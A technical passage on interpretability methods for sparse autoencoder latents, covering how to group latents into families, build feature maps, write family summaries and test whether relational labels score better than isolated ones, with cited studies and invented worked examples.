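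Whether latents "fire together" depends on how much text counts as one occasion. On single tokens, the general punctuation latent P0 fires with P1, P2 and P4 but never with P3. In long passages all five fire, and so do most latents that are common in ordinary prose. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used blocks of 256 tokens to decide which latents fire together, for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. It then applied *spectral clustering*, which splits a graph into a preset number of groups while keeping the similarity between groups as low as possible. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. A summary of such a group should describe a kind of document rather than a concept.

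Grouping by decoder direction collects latents that add similar vectors to the activation, whether or not they ever fire together.

Grouping by label embedding puts together latents that the explainer described in similar words. Mistakes in the labels carry over to the families, so a latent that fires on "coffin" but is mislabelled as being about coffee would join a coffee family.

| Basis of the groups | What members share | Likely result for the punctuation latents |
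|---|---|---|
| Firing on the same tokens | They are active at the same moment | P0, P1, P2 and P4 together, P3 alone |
| Firing in the same passages | Subject, style or type of document | All five, with many unrelated latents |
| Decoder directions | The vector they add | P3 with P0, whose direction it has absorbed, and P1 with P2 |
| Label embeddings | The explainer's wording | P1 with P2, both labelled "periods", and perhaps all five |

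*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each of a set of GPT-2 Small latents as a small graph of the tokens that often appear near its strong activations, then groups latents whose graphs have a similar structure. The groups included punctuation-heavy patterns, languages and scripts, and code templates. Clustering by decoder cosine did not recover these groups. This was a proof of concept on a synthetic corpus.

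### Families in scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a method for finding families of latents with a general parent and more specific children. They trained their SAEs on text embeddings instead of a language model's internal activations. An OpenAI embedding model turned each of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts into a single vector, so a latent fires on a whole abstract. They trained separate SAEs for each field, in three main sizes: 3,072 latents with 16 active per abstract, 6,144 with 32, and 9,216 with 64.

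GPT-4o labelled each latent from the five abstracts that activated it most and some random abstracts that didn't activate it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the label and six abstracts, three of which activated the latent, and rated its confidence that each abstract would activate it. Latents could be included in a family only if the F1 score and the correlation between confidence and actual activation were both at least 0.8.

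To build the families, they counted the abstracts $C_{ij}$ on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire and divided by the number $f_i$ on which $i$ fires:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{f_i+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $i$ is the child and $j$ the parent, this is the coverage measure from the previous section. The researchers discarded values below 0.1 and kept the *maximum spanning tree*, the set of links with the highest total weight that connects the latents without forming a loop. They pointed each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A family is a latent with no incoming link plus every latent reachable from it. To find smaller families inside the larger ones, they removed the parents and rebuilt the tree, for a total of three rounds. They also removed near-duplicates whose overlap exceeded 0.6.

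This method would find most of the punctuation family if applied to single tokens. Suppose P0 fires on 1,000 tokens, including all 600 that the comma latent fires on, all 300 for P1 and all 50 for P2. The tree links each child to P0, and the links point away from P0 because it fires most often. P3 stays outside, as it did under the coverage test. The weight of the link between P0 and P2 depends on the divisor. Dividing their 50 shared tokens by P2's total gives 1, but dividing by P0's total gives 0.05, which is below the cut-off. A tree needs one weight per pair, so an implementation should use the larger value to avoid losing rare children.

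GPT-4o then wrote a description of each family from the labels of its members. To score the description, O'Neill and colleagues sampled abstracts that strongly activated the children and had GPT-4o use the description to predict whether each test abstract would activate the family. The table gives median scores. A family counts as clean if its description scores at least 0.8 on both measures. The *co-occurrence ratio* compares how often children fire with their parent to how often they fire with each other.

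| Abstracts | Latents in SAE | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Co-occurrence ratio | Latents in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 30% |
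| Computer science | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 41% |

If half of the test abstracts activate the family, a judge who always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.67, which is not far below 0.73. The correlations are more informative, and all six medians are below the 0.8 required of each member. Selection may explain part of this gap, since a test on six abstracts is noisy and the members are the latents that did well on it. But family descriptions still seem to predict firing less well than the labels of individual members.

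In astrophysics, the co-occurrence ratios support the idea of a parent with separate children, but in the largest computer science SAE, children fire with each other almost as often as with their parent. Families with higher ratios tended to have better descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.22. O'Neill and colleagues show some low-scoring families, which they consider mostly spurious.

A list of members describes a good family fairly well. For example, one astrophysics family on machine learning includes latents for deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. To look for hidden structure in the families, the researchers reconstructed the embeddings from one family's latents alone and plotted them. Abstracts that activate only one member lie along a straight line, and they saw no curves or other shapes that would require a joint description.

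### Weekdays, months and other ordered families

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used the same kind of plot and did find such shapes. They grouped latents by decoder direction. For GPT-2 Small, they used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups. The Mistral 7B SAE, with 65,536 latents, was too large for that method, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, deleted links below 0.5 and took the connected components as groups, which gave about 2,700.

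For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from its members alone and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation. In both models, one group formed a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and another formed a circle of the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. In the Mistral plots, "weekend" appears between Saturday and Sunday, and seasons appear among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

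A list such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that the latents together give a position on a circle.

Links between similar latents can connect a whole family even when its directions form a circle, as the days of the week might. If the seven directions are evenly spaced, adjacent days have a cosine of $\cos(360°/7)\approx0.62$, days two steps apart −0.22, and days three steps apart −0.90. A cut-off of 0.5 links only adjacent days, which is enough to connect all seven latents. A cut-off of 0.7 would miss the family, as would a rule requiring every pair to be similar. Real weekday latents also share a common component, which raises all of these cosines.

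Engels and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the cut-off for Mistral. A low cut-off put all the latents in one group, a high one left each latent in its own group, and the weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range in between. Changing the number of neighbours per latent made little difference.

They also tested whether the model uses the circle. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then changed only the position on the circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. In layer 8, a circle fitted in the plane found by the clustering worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the model's activations, with average effects of −2.01 and −2.58 on the scores that decide the next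 word. So in this case, a description of the whole family matches something the model computes with.

Such families may be rare, or hard to find by this method. Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 of the Mistral groups and found no other clear examples. They also built an automatic test that scores a group higher when its plot can't be split into independent or separately occurring parts. The test ranked the circles for weekdays, years and months 9th, 15th and 28th among the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, so a labeller could use it to choose which plots to inspect.

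Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more ordered families in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature and colour. Among the latents for years, some respond to the last digit and fire every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. A good summary of that family would need to mention both.

They also disagree with Engels and colleagues about how to find these families. They took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature and compared all nine using five similarity measures. Decoder cosine didn't separate the three families, and neither did correlation between activations. The best results came from the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and from an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It assigns a probability to each pattern of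 active and inactive latents:

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents fire together more often than their other relationships explain, and negative if they fire together less often. Linking latents whose couplings are strong, whether positive or negative, can therefore group siblings that never fire on the same token, such as latents for Monday and Tuesday.

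Nine latents are too few to settle which measure is best, and decoder cosine did find the weekday circle in two other models. Detecting negative couplings also takes a lot of data. If two unrelated latents each fire on 1% of ten million tokens, they should coincide about 1,000 times, so zero coincidences would be strong evidence that they are related. If each fires on 0.01%, they should coincide only 0.1 times on average, so zero coincidences would be unsurprising. Even a real negative coupling may only show that two latents respond to different words. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because some latents respond to parts of several structures. Until there is a larger comparison, it makes sense to group latents by both direction and firing, and to prioritise families that appear both ways.

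### How many groups, and whether they last

The number of families should depend on the purpose, since a dictionary has no single correct number. Li and colleagues' two groups and three groups are both reasonable descriptions of the same latents at different levels of detail. A map of a whole dictionary might need twenty regions, while an explainer writing about near-duplicates needs families small enough to fit in one prompt.

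Within that range, the most trustworthy groups are those that change little when the settings change slightly. The self-driving study includes a table of how its groups change with the correlation cut-off, and any published set of families should have one. To track a family across settings, a labeller can find the most similar group at each setting and compute its Jaccard overlap with the original. If a family of five keeps four members and gains one new one, the overlap is $4/6\approx0.67$.

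The same comparison works for different samples of text, by forming groups from each half of the corpus and comparing the results. For whole sets of groups, *adjusted mutual information* measures the agreement between two ways of dividing the same latents, and corrects for chance so that unrelated divisions score about zero. Li and colleagues used it to compare groups based on firing with groups based on decoder cosine, and found agreement 954 standard deviations above that of randomly shuffled groups. This rules out chance, but with thousands of latents even modest agreement can be that significant. The result also doesn't show that two or three is the right number of groups.

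Rerunning the clustering with another random seed is a weaker test, because it only checks the clustering algorithm. Retraining the SAE is a much stricter test, since fewer than half of the latents may have a counterpart in the new dictionary. Families could be more stable than their members. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can divide the same curved structure in different places, so a new dictionary might cover the weekdays with different latents. To test this, a labeller would have to compare the texts that activate each family, because the two dictionaries have no latents in common.

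### Feature maps

A feature map is a two-dimensional picture of a dictionary in which nearby points should be related latents. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents an interactive one for Meta's Llama model. Goodfire made it with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the original space when arranging the points on a plane. The post highlights clusters that the researchers found interesting, including ones for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics and programming, and one for phonetics and individual characters. It doesn't explain how the clusters got their names.

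Goodfire trained this SAE only on internet chat data and removed about 3.5% of its latents because they were harmful or never fired. A gap on the map could therefore reflect the training data or the removal of latents instead of the model. Goodfire deprecated the demo and its API in February 2026.

O'Neill and colleagues published UMAP plots of their astrophysics latents, with region labels written by a language model. Their website also shows individual families as graphs, where a point's size shows how often the latent fires and its colour shows how well the latent's label predicts firing.

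Li and colleagues named their groups in a way that is easier to check. They ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded, for each block of 256 tokens, which group had the largest share of its latents firing. They then counted how often each group came first in each type of document. The name "code and mathematics" comes from the texts that activate that group, and anyone can repeat the count on new documents.

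Maps can also show regions that don't exist. No more than three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other. Unrelated latents have decoder directions at nearly right angles, so a thousand of them are all about equally far apart in the original space. A flat map of them has to place some pairs closer together than others, so its clumps and gaps may not reflect any structure in the latents.

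This makes isolated points hard to interpret. On Goodfire's map, many latents for special formatting tokens and repeated parts of chat data sit apart from the main cloud. Goodfire suggests that their vectors may be unusually long or that the model may have memorised the repeated text. The first explanation works only if the map uses a distance that depends on vector length, which cosine distance does not. The layout may instead be exaggerating a small difference.

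Simple checks on a region include redrawing the map with several seeds, running the same algorithm on an equal number of random directions to see what clumps appear, and comparing average similarity inside and outside the region in the original space. Forming the groups first and using the map only to display them is safer still. Li and colleagues did this with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP, colouring the plot by groups they had already computed.

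### Writing a family summary

The procedure below draws on these results, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a family has 60 latents that fire on expressions of time. Before the explainer sees anything, set aside 20 random members for testing. From the other 40, choose 12 to show:

- Four *central* members, with the highest average similarity to the rest of the family. They make the common theme clear.
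- Four *marginal* members, with the lowest average similarity. They show where the theme ends and which latents may not belong.
- Four random members, to show what is typical.

If four of the 40 latents don't belong, a random sample of 12 would miss all four 22% of the time, so the marginal members are worth including. Ten marked 32-token excerpts for each of the 12 latents, spread over its activation range, take about 3,800 tokens. Labels can go alongside the excerpts but shouldn't replace them.

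The summary should state the shared theme, how the members differ and which ones don't fit. For an invented family of weekday latents, it might be "The shared theme is days of the week. Each latent except W8 and W9 fires on the name of one day, and the directions of these latents form a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. W8 fires on 'weekend', and its direction lies between those for Saturday and Sunday. W9 fires on shop opening hours and may not belong." If the family has a parent, the summary should also name it and list any cases that only the parent covers, as in the punctuation example.

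An explainer given the labels of seven weekday latents will probably mention calendar order whether or not the latents reflect it, because the order of the days is in its training data. A claim that the latents follow calendar order therefore needs a measurement, such as the plot that Engels and colleagues used. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so finding the calendar order by chance is unlikely.

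### Testing the summary on unseen members

A summary of a good family should let a judge recognise members that the explainer never saw. In a *held-out membership test*, the judge reads the summary and some excerpts from one latent, without its label, and decides whether the latent belongs to the family. The test includes the 20 members set aside earlier and 20 outsiders. Half of the outsiders should come from the most similar families, which here might be clock times and durations, and half from anywhere in the dictionary.

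These are invented results for three summaries of a time family that covers weekdays, months and years. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of members accepted and the share of outsiders rejected, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Summary | Members accepted | Similar outsiders accepted | Random outsiders accepted | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calendar dates: weekdays, months and years" | 18 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
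| "Days of the week" | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| "Words that give context for events" | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The last summary is broad enough to fit almost anything. It accepts every member and has a respectable F1 score, but it barely helps a judge tell the family apart from others. F1 doesn't count correctly rejected outsiders, so it penalises broad themes too little. Results for similar and random outsiders should appear separately, because a summary that accepts only similar outsiders may just need a sharper boundary.

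Another way to test a summary, used by O'Neill and colleagues, is to ask a judge whether any member of the family would fire on a given text. The results become harder to interpret as families grow. If each of 20 latents fires by accident on a random 2% of texts, independently of the others, at least one fires on $1-0.98^{20}\approx33\%$ of them. A judge using an accurate summary would predict no firing on texts outside the theme, and would be marked wrong on about a third of them.

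Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, ran into this problem with groups built for known categories. They used Llama 3 8B and English text in which linguists had labelled each word with one of 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, a classifier ranked the latents by how strongly they indicated it. The group was the fewest top-ranked latents needed for 95% of the words with that label to activate at least one of them.

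On new text, most groups again fired on at least 95% of their words, but they often fired on other words too. A *distinctiveness* score measures this by dividing the rate at which the right group fires on a type of word by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The average score was 0.27, and it would be 0.06 if every group fired equally often. If the right group fires 95% of the time, a score of 0.27 means that two or three wrong groups usually fire with it. In a separate test on short, simple sentences, the groups found 94% of the correct types, but only 19% of their predictions were right.

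Some of the overlap occurs because words like "drink" can be nouns or verbs. Even so, "nouns" would be a misleading summary for a group that fires on almost every noun and on many other words. Counting only strong activations, or requiring several members to fire, would probably reduce false alarms but also miss some real cases.

The membership test uses excerpts because a summary can describe the labels' wording instead of the latents' behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues' family descriptions carry this risk, since GPT-4o wrote them from the members' labels alone. When matching latents between dictionaries, they found three astrophysics latents grouped with the same latent of a smaller SAE. The three were labelled "Luminous Blue Variables" (a type of star), "Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) Models" (a model of the universe) and "Lyman Break Galaxies" (a type of galaxy). The researchers suggest that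 the similarity may come from the acronyms LBV, LTB and LBG, which a summary written from the labels alone could miss.

An explainer with only these three labels would probably write "topics in astrophysics", which fits every latent in that dictionary. With the excerpts and marked tokens, it could identify the acronyms, and a judge could test that pattern on other members. If no proposed summary separates the members from outsiders, the labeller should record the group as unexplained or split it and try again.

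## Testing whether relational labels score better

Unlike the membership test for family summaries, detection tests for single labels rarely include texts that activate close relatives of the target latent. They usually draw their non-activating texts at random from a corpus, so a label's score barely drops if it also fits the target's siblings.

### Why random texts favour broad labels

Suppose a coffee latent has several siblings, and a judge tests two labels for it. The broad label is "references to coffee" and the narrow one is "coffee as a drink, not as a crop". *Recall* is the share of texts activating the latent that the judge accepts as matching the label, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of texts not activating it that the judge accepts. The numbers in this example are invented.

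| Label | Recall | False-positive rate, random texts | False-positive rate, siblings' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Narrow | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

These rates give the following balanced accuracies:

| Silent texts in the test | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.95 + 0.95)/2 = 0.95 | (0.80 + 0.99)/2 = 0.895 |
| Siblings' | (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525 | (0.80 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825 |

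The broad label scores higher against random texts, because the narrow label loses 0.075 from its lower recall and gains only 0.02 from its higher precision. The ranking reverses against siblings' texts, where the broad label does little better than guessing.

The labels score equally when about 15% of the silent texts come from siblings, so the narrow label would score higher with 16 such texts in 100. A random sample will seldom contain that many. At the rate of one in 50 assumed earlier for P2, 100 random silent texts would contain about two.

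Balanced accuracy also favours the broad label because it gives firing and silent texts equal weight, although silent texts are far more common. If the latent fires on one ordinary text in 1,000, it would fire on 1.9% of the texts the judge accepted under the broad label and 7.4% of those accepted under the narrow one.

Both rankings are valid, so a test should report both numbers. Someone collecting every text about coffee would prefer the broad label, while someone choosing between five coffee latents would prefer the narrow one.

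EleutherAI found the same effect in real labels in 2024. Its researchers replaced random non-activating texts with the top ten activating examples from the ten nearest latents by decoder cosine. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance, and it recovered as they used more distant neighbours. But they didn't remove texts on which the tested latent also fires, so the test could count a correct "yes" as a mistake.

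This flaw probably explains only part of the drop. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the texts on which a latent fires and 20% of the others. If the latent fires on a share $q$ of its neighbours' texts, the measured balanced accuracy is $0.8-0.3q$. The accuracy is 0.65 if the latent fires on half of those texts, and falls to 0.5 only if it fires on all of them.

### The discrimination score

McCann proposes a score that builds the siblings into the test. For a latent $f$ with label $E(f)$, it is

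$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{D}(f)}\mathbb{E}_{(t^+,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(f)$ is a set of $k$ similar latents, and $J(t,E(f))$ is the probability the judge gives that the latent fires on text $t$, given only the label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record where every latent fires on a reference corpus.
2. Take the $k=8$ latents with the highest Jaccard overlap with $f$.
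3. For each neighbour $g$, draw $m=4$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $f$ fires on $t^+$ but $g$ doesn't, and $g$ fires on $t^-$ but $f$ doesn't.
4. Ask the judge about each text separately, and count the pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher probability.

This makes 32 pairs and 64 judge calls per latent. A label that fits both latents equally well should score about 0.5, and a label that always separates them scores 1. McCann defines the score but didn't compute it for any latent, because the study used no language model as a judge.

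Paulo and colleagues test each label on 200 texts and show the judge five at a time, so a detection score takes 40 calls. McCann's estimate that the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score would be right only if a detection score took two calls. If none of the eight neighbours fires on the four $t^+$ texts, the same four can be reused for every neighbour, which reduces the test's 64 calls to 36.

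The formula also needs a rule for ties, which it currently counts as failures. A judge that can answer only yes or no will often tie by giving both texts the same answer. With the invented coffee labels, and assuming independent errors, the judge would accept $t^+$ and reject $t^-$ in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of pairs for the broad label, and tie in 86%. The label would score 0.095 instead of about 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success gives 0.525 for the broad label and 0.825 for the narrow one, the same as their balanced accuracies on siblings' texts.

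Neighbours should come from both Jaccard overlap and decoder cosine, as in the explainer's prompt. No text can serve as $t^+$ when the latent under test is a child and the neighbour is its parent. For example, the espresso latent D fires only where the coffee latent A does. The tester has to drop such pairs and check their labels in another way. When two latents fire in the same text but on different tokens, the test should ask about one marked token.

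With 32 pairs, guessing gives a score of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09. The score is too noisy to judge one label, but an average over several hundred latents is precise enough to compare two labelling methods. A detection score is also necessary to catch purely negative labels.

### What the proof about detection scores shows

McCann supports the new score with a proof that detection scores cannot reveal label collisions. If two latents have the same label and fire on exactly the same texts in the test set, they must get the same detection score, because that score depends only on the label and on which texts activate the latent.

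That is correct, but we learn little from it about latents that differ. If two latents fire on all the same texts, the test set contains no evidence that they need different labels. The discrimination score can't separate them either, because there is no text on which one fires without the other. McCann claims more broadly in the introduction that the score stays the same for any two latents with the same label, which the proof doesn't establish.

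P1 and P2 are a counterexample. Both are labelled "periods", but they fire on different tokens. Suppose a judge applies the label literally to 100 marked tokens on which P1 fires and 100 on which it is silent. If none of the silent tokens are periods, the label scores 1.0. If 50 of them are periods on which P2 fires, it scores 0.75. The two cases differ only in their silent examples.

McCann concedes that identical firing is a strong assumption, but argues that latents with the same label tend to fire in similar places, since otherwise an expert wouldn't have given them the same label. That may be true of many of the plural-noun latents, but it is false for siblings that divide a parent's tokens between them, which are the latents that most need contrastive labels. Detection scoring misses collisions because the test doesn't include texts that activate sibling latents. Adding those texts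 would fix much of the problem without a new score.

### Dividing by the size of the cluster

McCann's cheaper proposal, *collision-adjusted detection*, needs no further judge calls. It divides the detection score by the number of latents with the same label:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(f)=\frac{S_{\text{det}}(f)}{|\mathcal{C}_E(f)|}$$

For the label "plural nouns", this would divide every score by 101.

A labeller can evade the penalty by rewording a label. If P1 and P2 both have the label "periods" and a detection score of 0.95, each gets an adjusted score of 0.475. If the labeller changes P2's label to "full stops", both scores return to 0.95, although the labels still don't separate the latents. An explainer trained on this score would be rewarded for using synonyms. Clustering the labels by meaning would catch "full stops" but, as in a collision audit, could also penalise good contrastive labels.

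Dividing the score by cluster size also fails to account for the 0.5 that guessing would score. A random label that no other latent has would keep its 0.5 and outrank an accurate label that scores 0.95 but is shared by two latents, since that label would drop to 0.475. The result also depends on how much of the dictionary has labels, as any count of shared labels does. Cluster size is more useful reported separately, because it shows how many other latents a label might refer to.

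### Tests for families and for parents

A *picking test* measures whether labels separate the members of a family. The judge sees ten new excerpts from one latent, with the firing tokens marked, and the labels of every family member in random order, then chooses the label that fits. With the draft labels for the punctuation latents, a perfect judge could only guess between P1 and P2, so its average accuracy would be 80%. Changing one of those two labels to the synonym "full stops" wouldn't help, because the judge still couldn't tell them apart. With the revised labels, it could reach 100%.

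Using ten excerpts also avoids a problem caused by P0 firing together with its children. A single comma fits the labels of both P0 and P4, but a set of commas, periods and colons fits only P0's label.

The tester can also measure resolution from the judge's choices, by computing how much information a choice carries about which latent the excerpts came from. Unlike a count of identical labels, this measure doesn't depend on wording. For the five drafts it is $\log_2 5-\tfrac{2}{5}\approx1.92$ bits, out of a maximum of 2.32.

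Some latents differ mainly in their effect on the output, so the picking test for them needs generated text. He et al. amplify a latent while the model writes, do the same for two random latents, and ask a judge which of the three sets of texts fits the label. Chance is one in three. On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia's default labels passed for 69.3% of latents and SAEExplainer's for 76.0%. Replacing the two random latents with siblings would show whether a label identifies one latent's effect or only the general subject.

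For parents and children, the earlier check of the parent's label against the child's texts can become a score. The tester compares the share of the child's tokens that the judge accepts with the parent's coverage of the child. These are the values for two of the invented punctuation pairs:

| Child of P0 | Coverage | Accepted under "punctuation marks" | Accepted under "punctuation marks of all kinds, except question marks" |
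|---|---|---|---|
| P4, commas | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P3, question marks | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average gap between coverage and acceptance over all pairs in a dictionary measures inconsistency. Over P0's four children, the average gap is 0.25 for the isolated label and 0 for the relational one. Vague labels such as "text" and "text with letters in it" can be consistent too, so the gap is informative only for labels that also have good detection scores.

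### Controls

A relational label could score better for reasons unrelated to the latents it mentions, such as being longer and so giving the judge more information. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for length, although they believe shorter labels are generally more useful. Isolated and relational labels should therefore have the same word limit, and the isolated explainer should have the chance to use all of it.

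The instruction to contrast may also raise scores, because it may make the explainer write more carefully whichever latents it is given for comparison. To check this, the tester can give the explainer *shuffled neighbours*, which are the same number of excerpts in the same format but from unrelated latents. Only a gain over this control shows that the choice of neighbours helped.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) suggests a third control. It compares a trained explainer with a baseline that copies the description of the most similar latent in the training set. A similar control here would score a latent's own label and its nearest neighbour's label on the same texts. If the neighbour's label does as well, the test isn't measuring anything specific to the latent.

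#### Models with random weights

Good scores can also come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70b labelled 100 latents per SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the random copies scored similarly to the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

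One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. This is consistent with another of their measurements, the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "too" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers. In the random copies it tended to be lower, so their latents fired on one or a few tokens.

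Single-token latents are easy to contrast because labels like "the word 'too'" and "the word 'two'" already tell them apart. If relational labels improve scores as much on a copy of the model with random weights as on the trained model, they may only be separating words. Reporting the improvement separately for latents with low and high token entropy would test for this within the trained model.

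#### Tests without labels

Sometimes nobody can tell two latents apart from the texts that activate them, and then the label isn't at fault. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measure how recognisable a latent is without writing a label. In their *intruder detection* test, a judge sees five excerpts and has to find the odd one out. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other latents but not this one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

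The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a model can stand in for people on this task. The researchers' scores correlated with label-based scores for the same latents, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection.

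Taking the intruder from a sibling latent would test whether the two latents can be distinguished at all. To compare the result directly with a label's score, the tester can rerun the discrimination test on the same pairs of texts, showing the judge four of the latent's excerpts instead of the label. If the judge scores 0.90 with the excerpts and 0.60 with the label, the label leaves out something visible in the texts. If both scores are near 0.5, the latents may be duplicates, or may differ only in their effect on the output.

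Paulo and Belrose also found that differences in activation strength can reveal an intruder. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70b picked out the weak one 51% of the time, although all five activated the same latent. A discrimination test should therefore draw $t^+$ and $t^-$ from the same part of each latent's activation range.

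A latent can also fail to fire on texts that clearly fit its pattern, so a judge with a perfect label would appear to make false positives. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separates this problem from bad labels by having a language model write new texts similar to the activating ones and counting how often the latent fires on them. The test doesn't use a label, so a low count points to a problem with the latent.

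#### A test in which every label failed

A comparison of labels is only informative if some of them score above chance. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 report, compares three ways of labelling 40 random latents from Gemma 3 27B. One is a standard method that uses activating examples, and the other two use plain-language descriptions of the model's activations. With Claude models as explainer and judge, all three scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

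Each method's score comes from about 800 judgements. The standard error for guessing on that many is under two percentage points, so sample size can't explain the result. The choice of examples is a more likely cause. The explainer worked from each latent's five strongest examples, and the judge's positive texts were the next ten, a split the author calls inadequate. One label described instructional text about Redbubble, a print-on-demand site. It fitted the top three examples, but lower ones included a honey shop's list of common questions, a note about a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit.

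All three methods failed the test, so their near-equal scores don't show whether one is better than the others. Any comparison of isolated and relational labels needs a *positive control*, such as latents for known first letters with labels that a person has checked, because low scores on those labels would show that the test is faulty.

### What researchers have compared so far

None of the studies discussed here tests both isolated and relational labels for the same language-model latents on siblings' texts, so the evidence is partial. EleutherAI's neighbour test shows isolated labels failing on similar latents, but it includes no relational labels for comparison.

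The close negatives in Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's experiments didn't come from named siblings, and neither did the contrast images in the two vision studies, whose results conflicted. No study has compared parent-child labels or family summaries with isolated labels, even partially.

A vision benchmark could serve as a template for testing directly whether relational labels score better. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) samples 1,000 latents and five pairs of images for each, then asks a judge which image in a pair activates the latent more. The judge is given different kinds of explanation, including the images that activate the latent most, either alone or with those that activate it least. Because the latents and test pairs stay the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the explanation. However, the least activating images aren't near misses, so the benchmark doesn't test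 relational information.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on a language model could use the same design with four kinds of label. Each explainer sees 40 excerpts in total and has a limit of 20 words:

| Label | Excerpts from the latent | Other excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 40 | None |
| Random contrast | 20 | 20 random silent texts |
| Relational | 20 | Five from each of four neighbours |
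| Shuffled | 20 | Five from each of four unrelated latents |

The sample should be drawn at random from latents that have close neighbours, not chosen by importance. In some models, results for the most important latents might not apply to another SAE trained on the same model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 47 of the 50 latents whose removal does the most damage in GPT-2 have no counterpart when the SAE is retrained, largely because different runs use different latents to reconstruct one dominant direction in the activations.

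Each latent gets eight neighbours, four by decoder cosine and four by Jaccard overlap. The explainer receives two of each kind, and the test uses all eight. The judge, a different model from the explainer, applies every label to 120 texts: 40 on which the latent fires, 40 random texts on which it is silent, and five that activate each neighbour but not the latent. All texts have the same length and one marked token, and come from documents that weren't shown to the explainer.

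The main result is the difference in balanced accuracy on neighbours' texts between the relational and the shuffled labels. The researchers should decide beforehand how much accuracy on random texts they would give up for a gain on neighbours' texts. With a limit of 0.02, they would reject the narrow coffee label, which loses 0.055 on random texts but gains 0.30 on siblings' texts.

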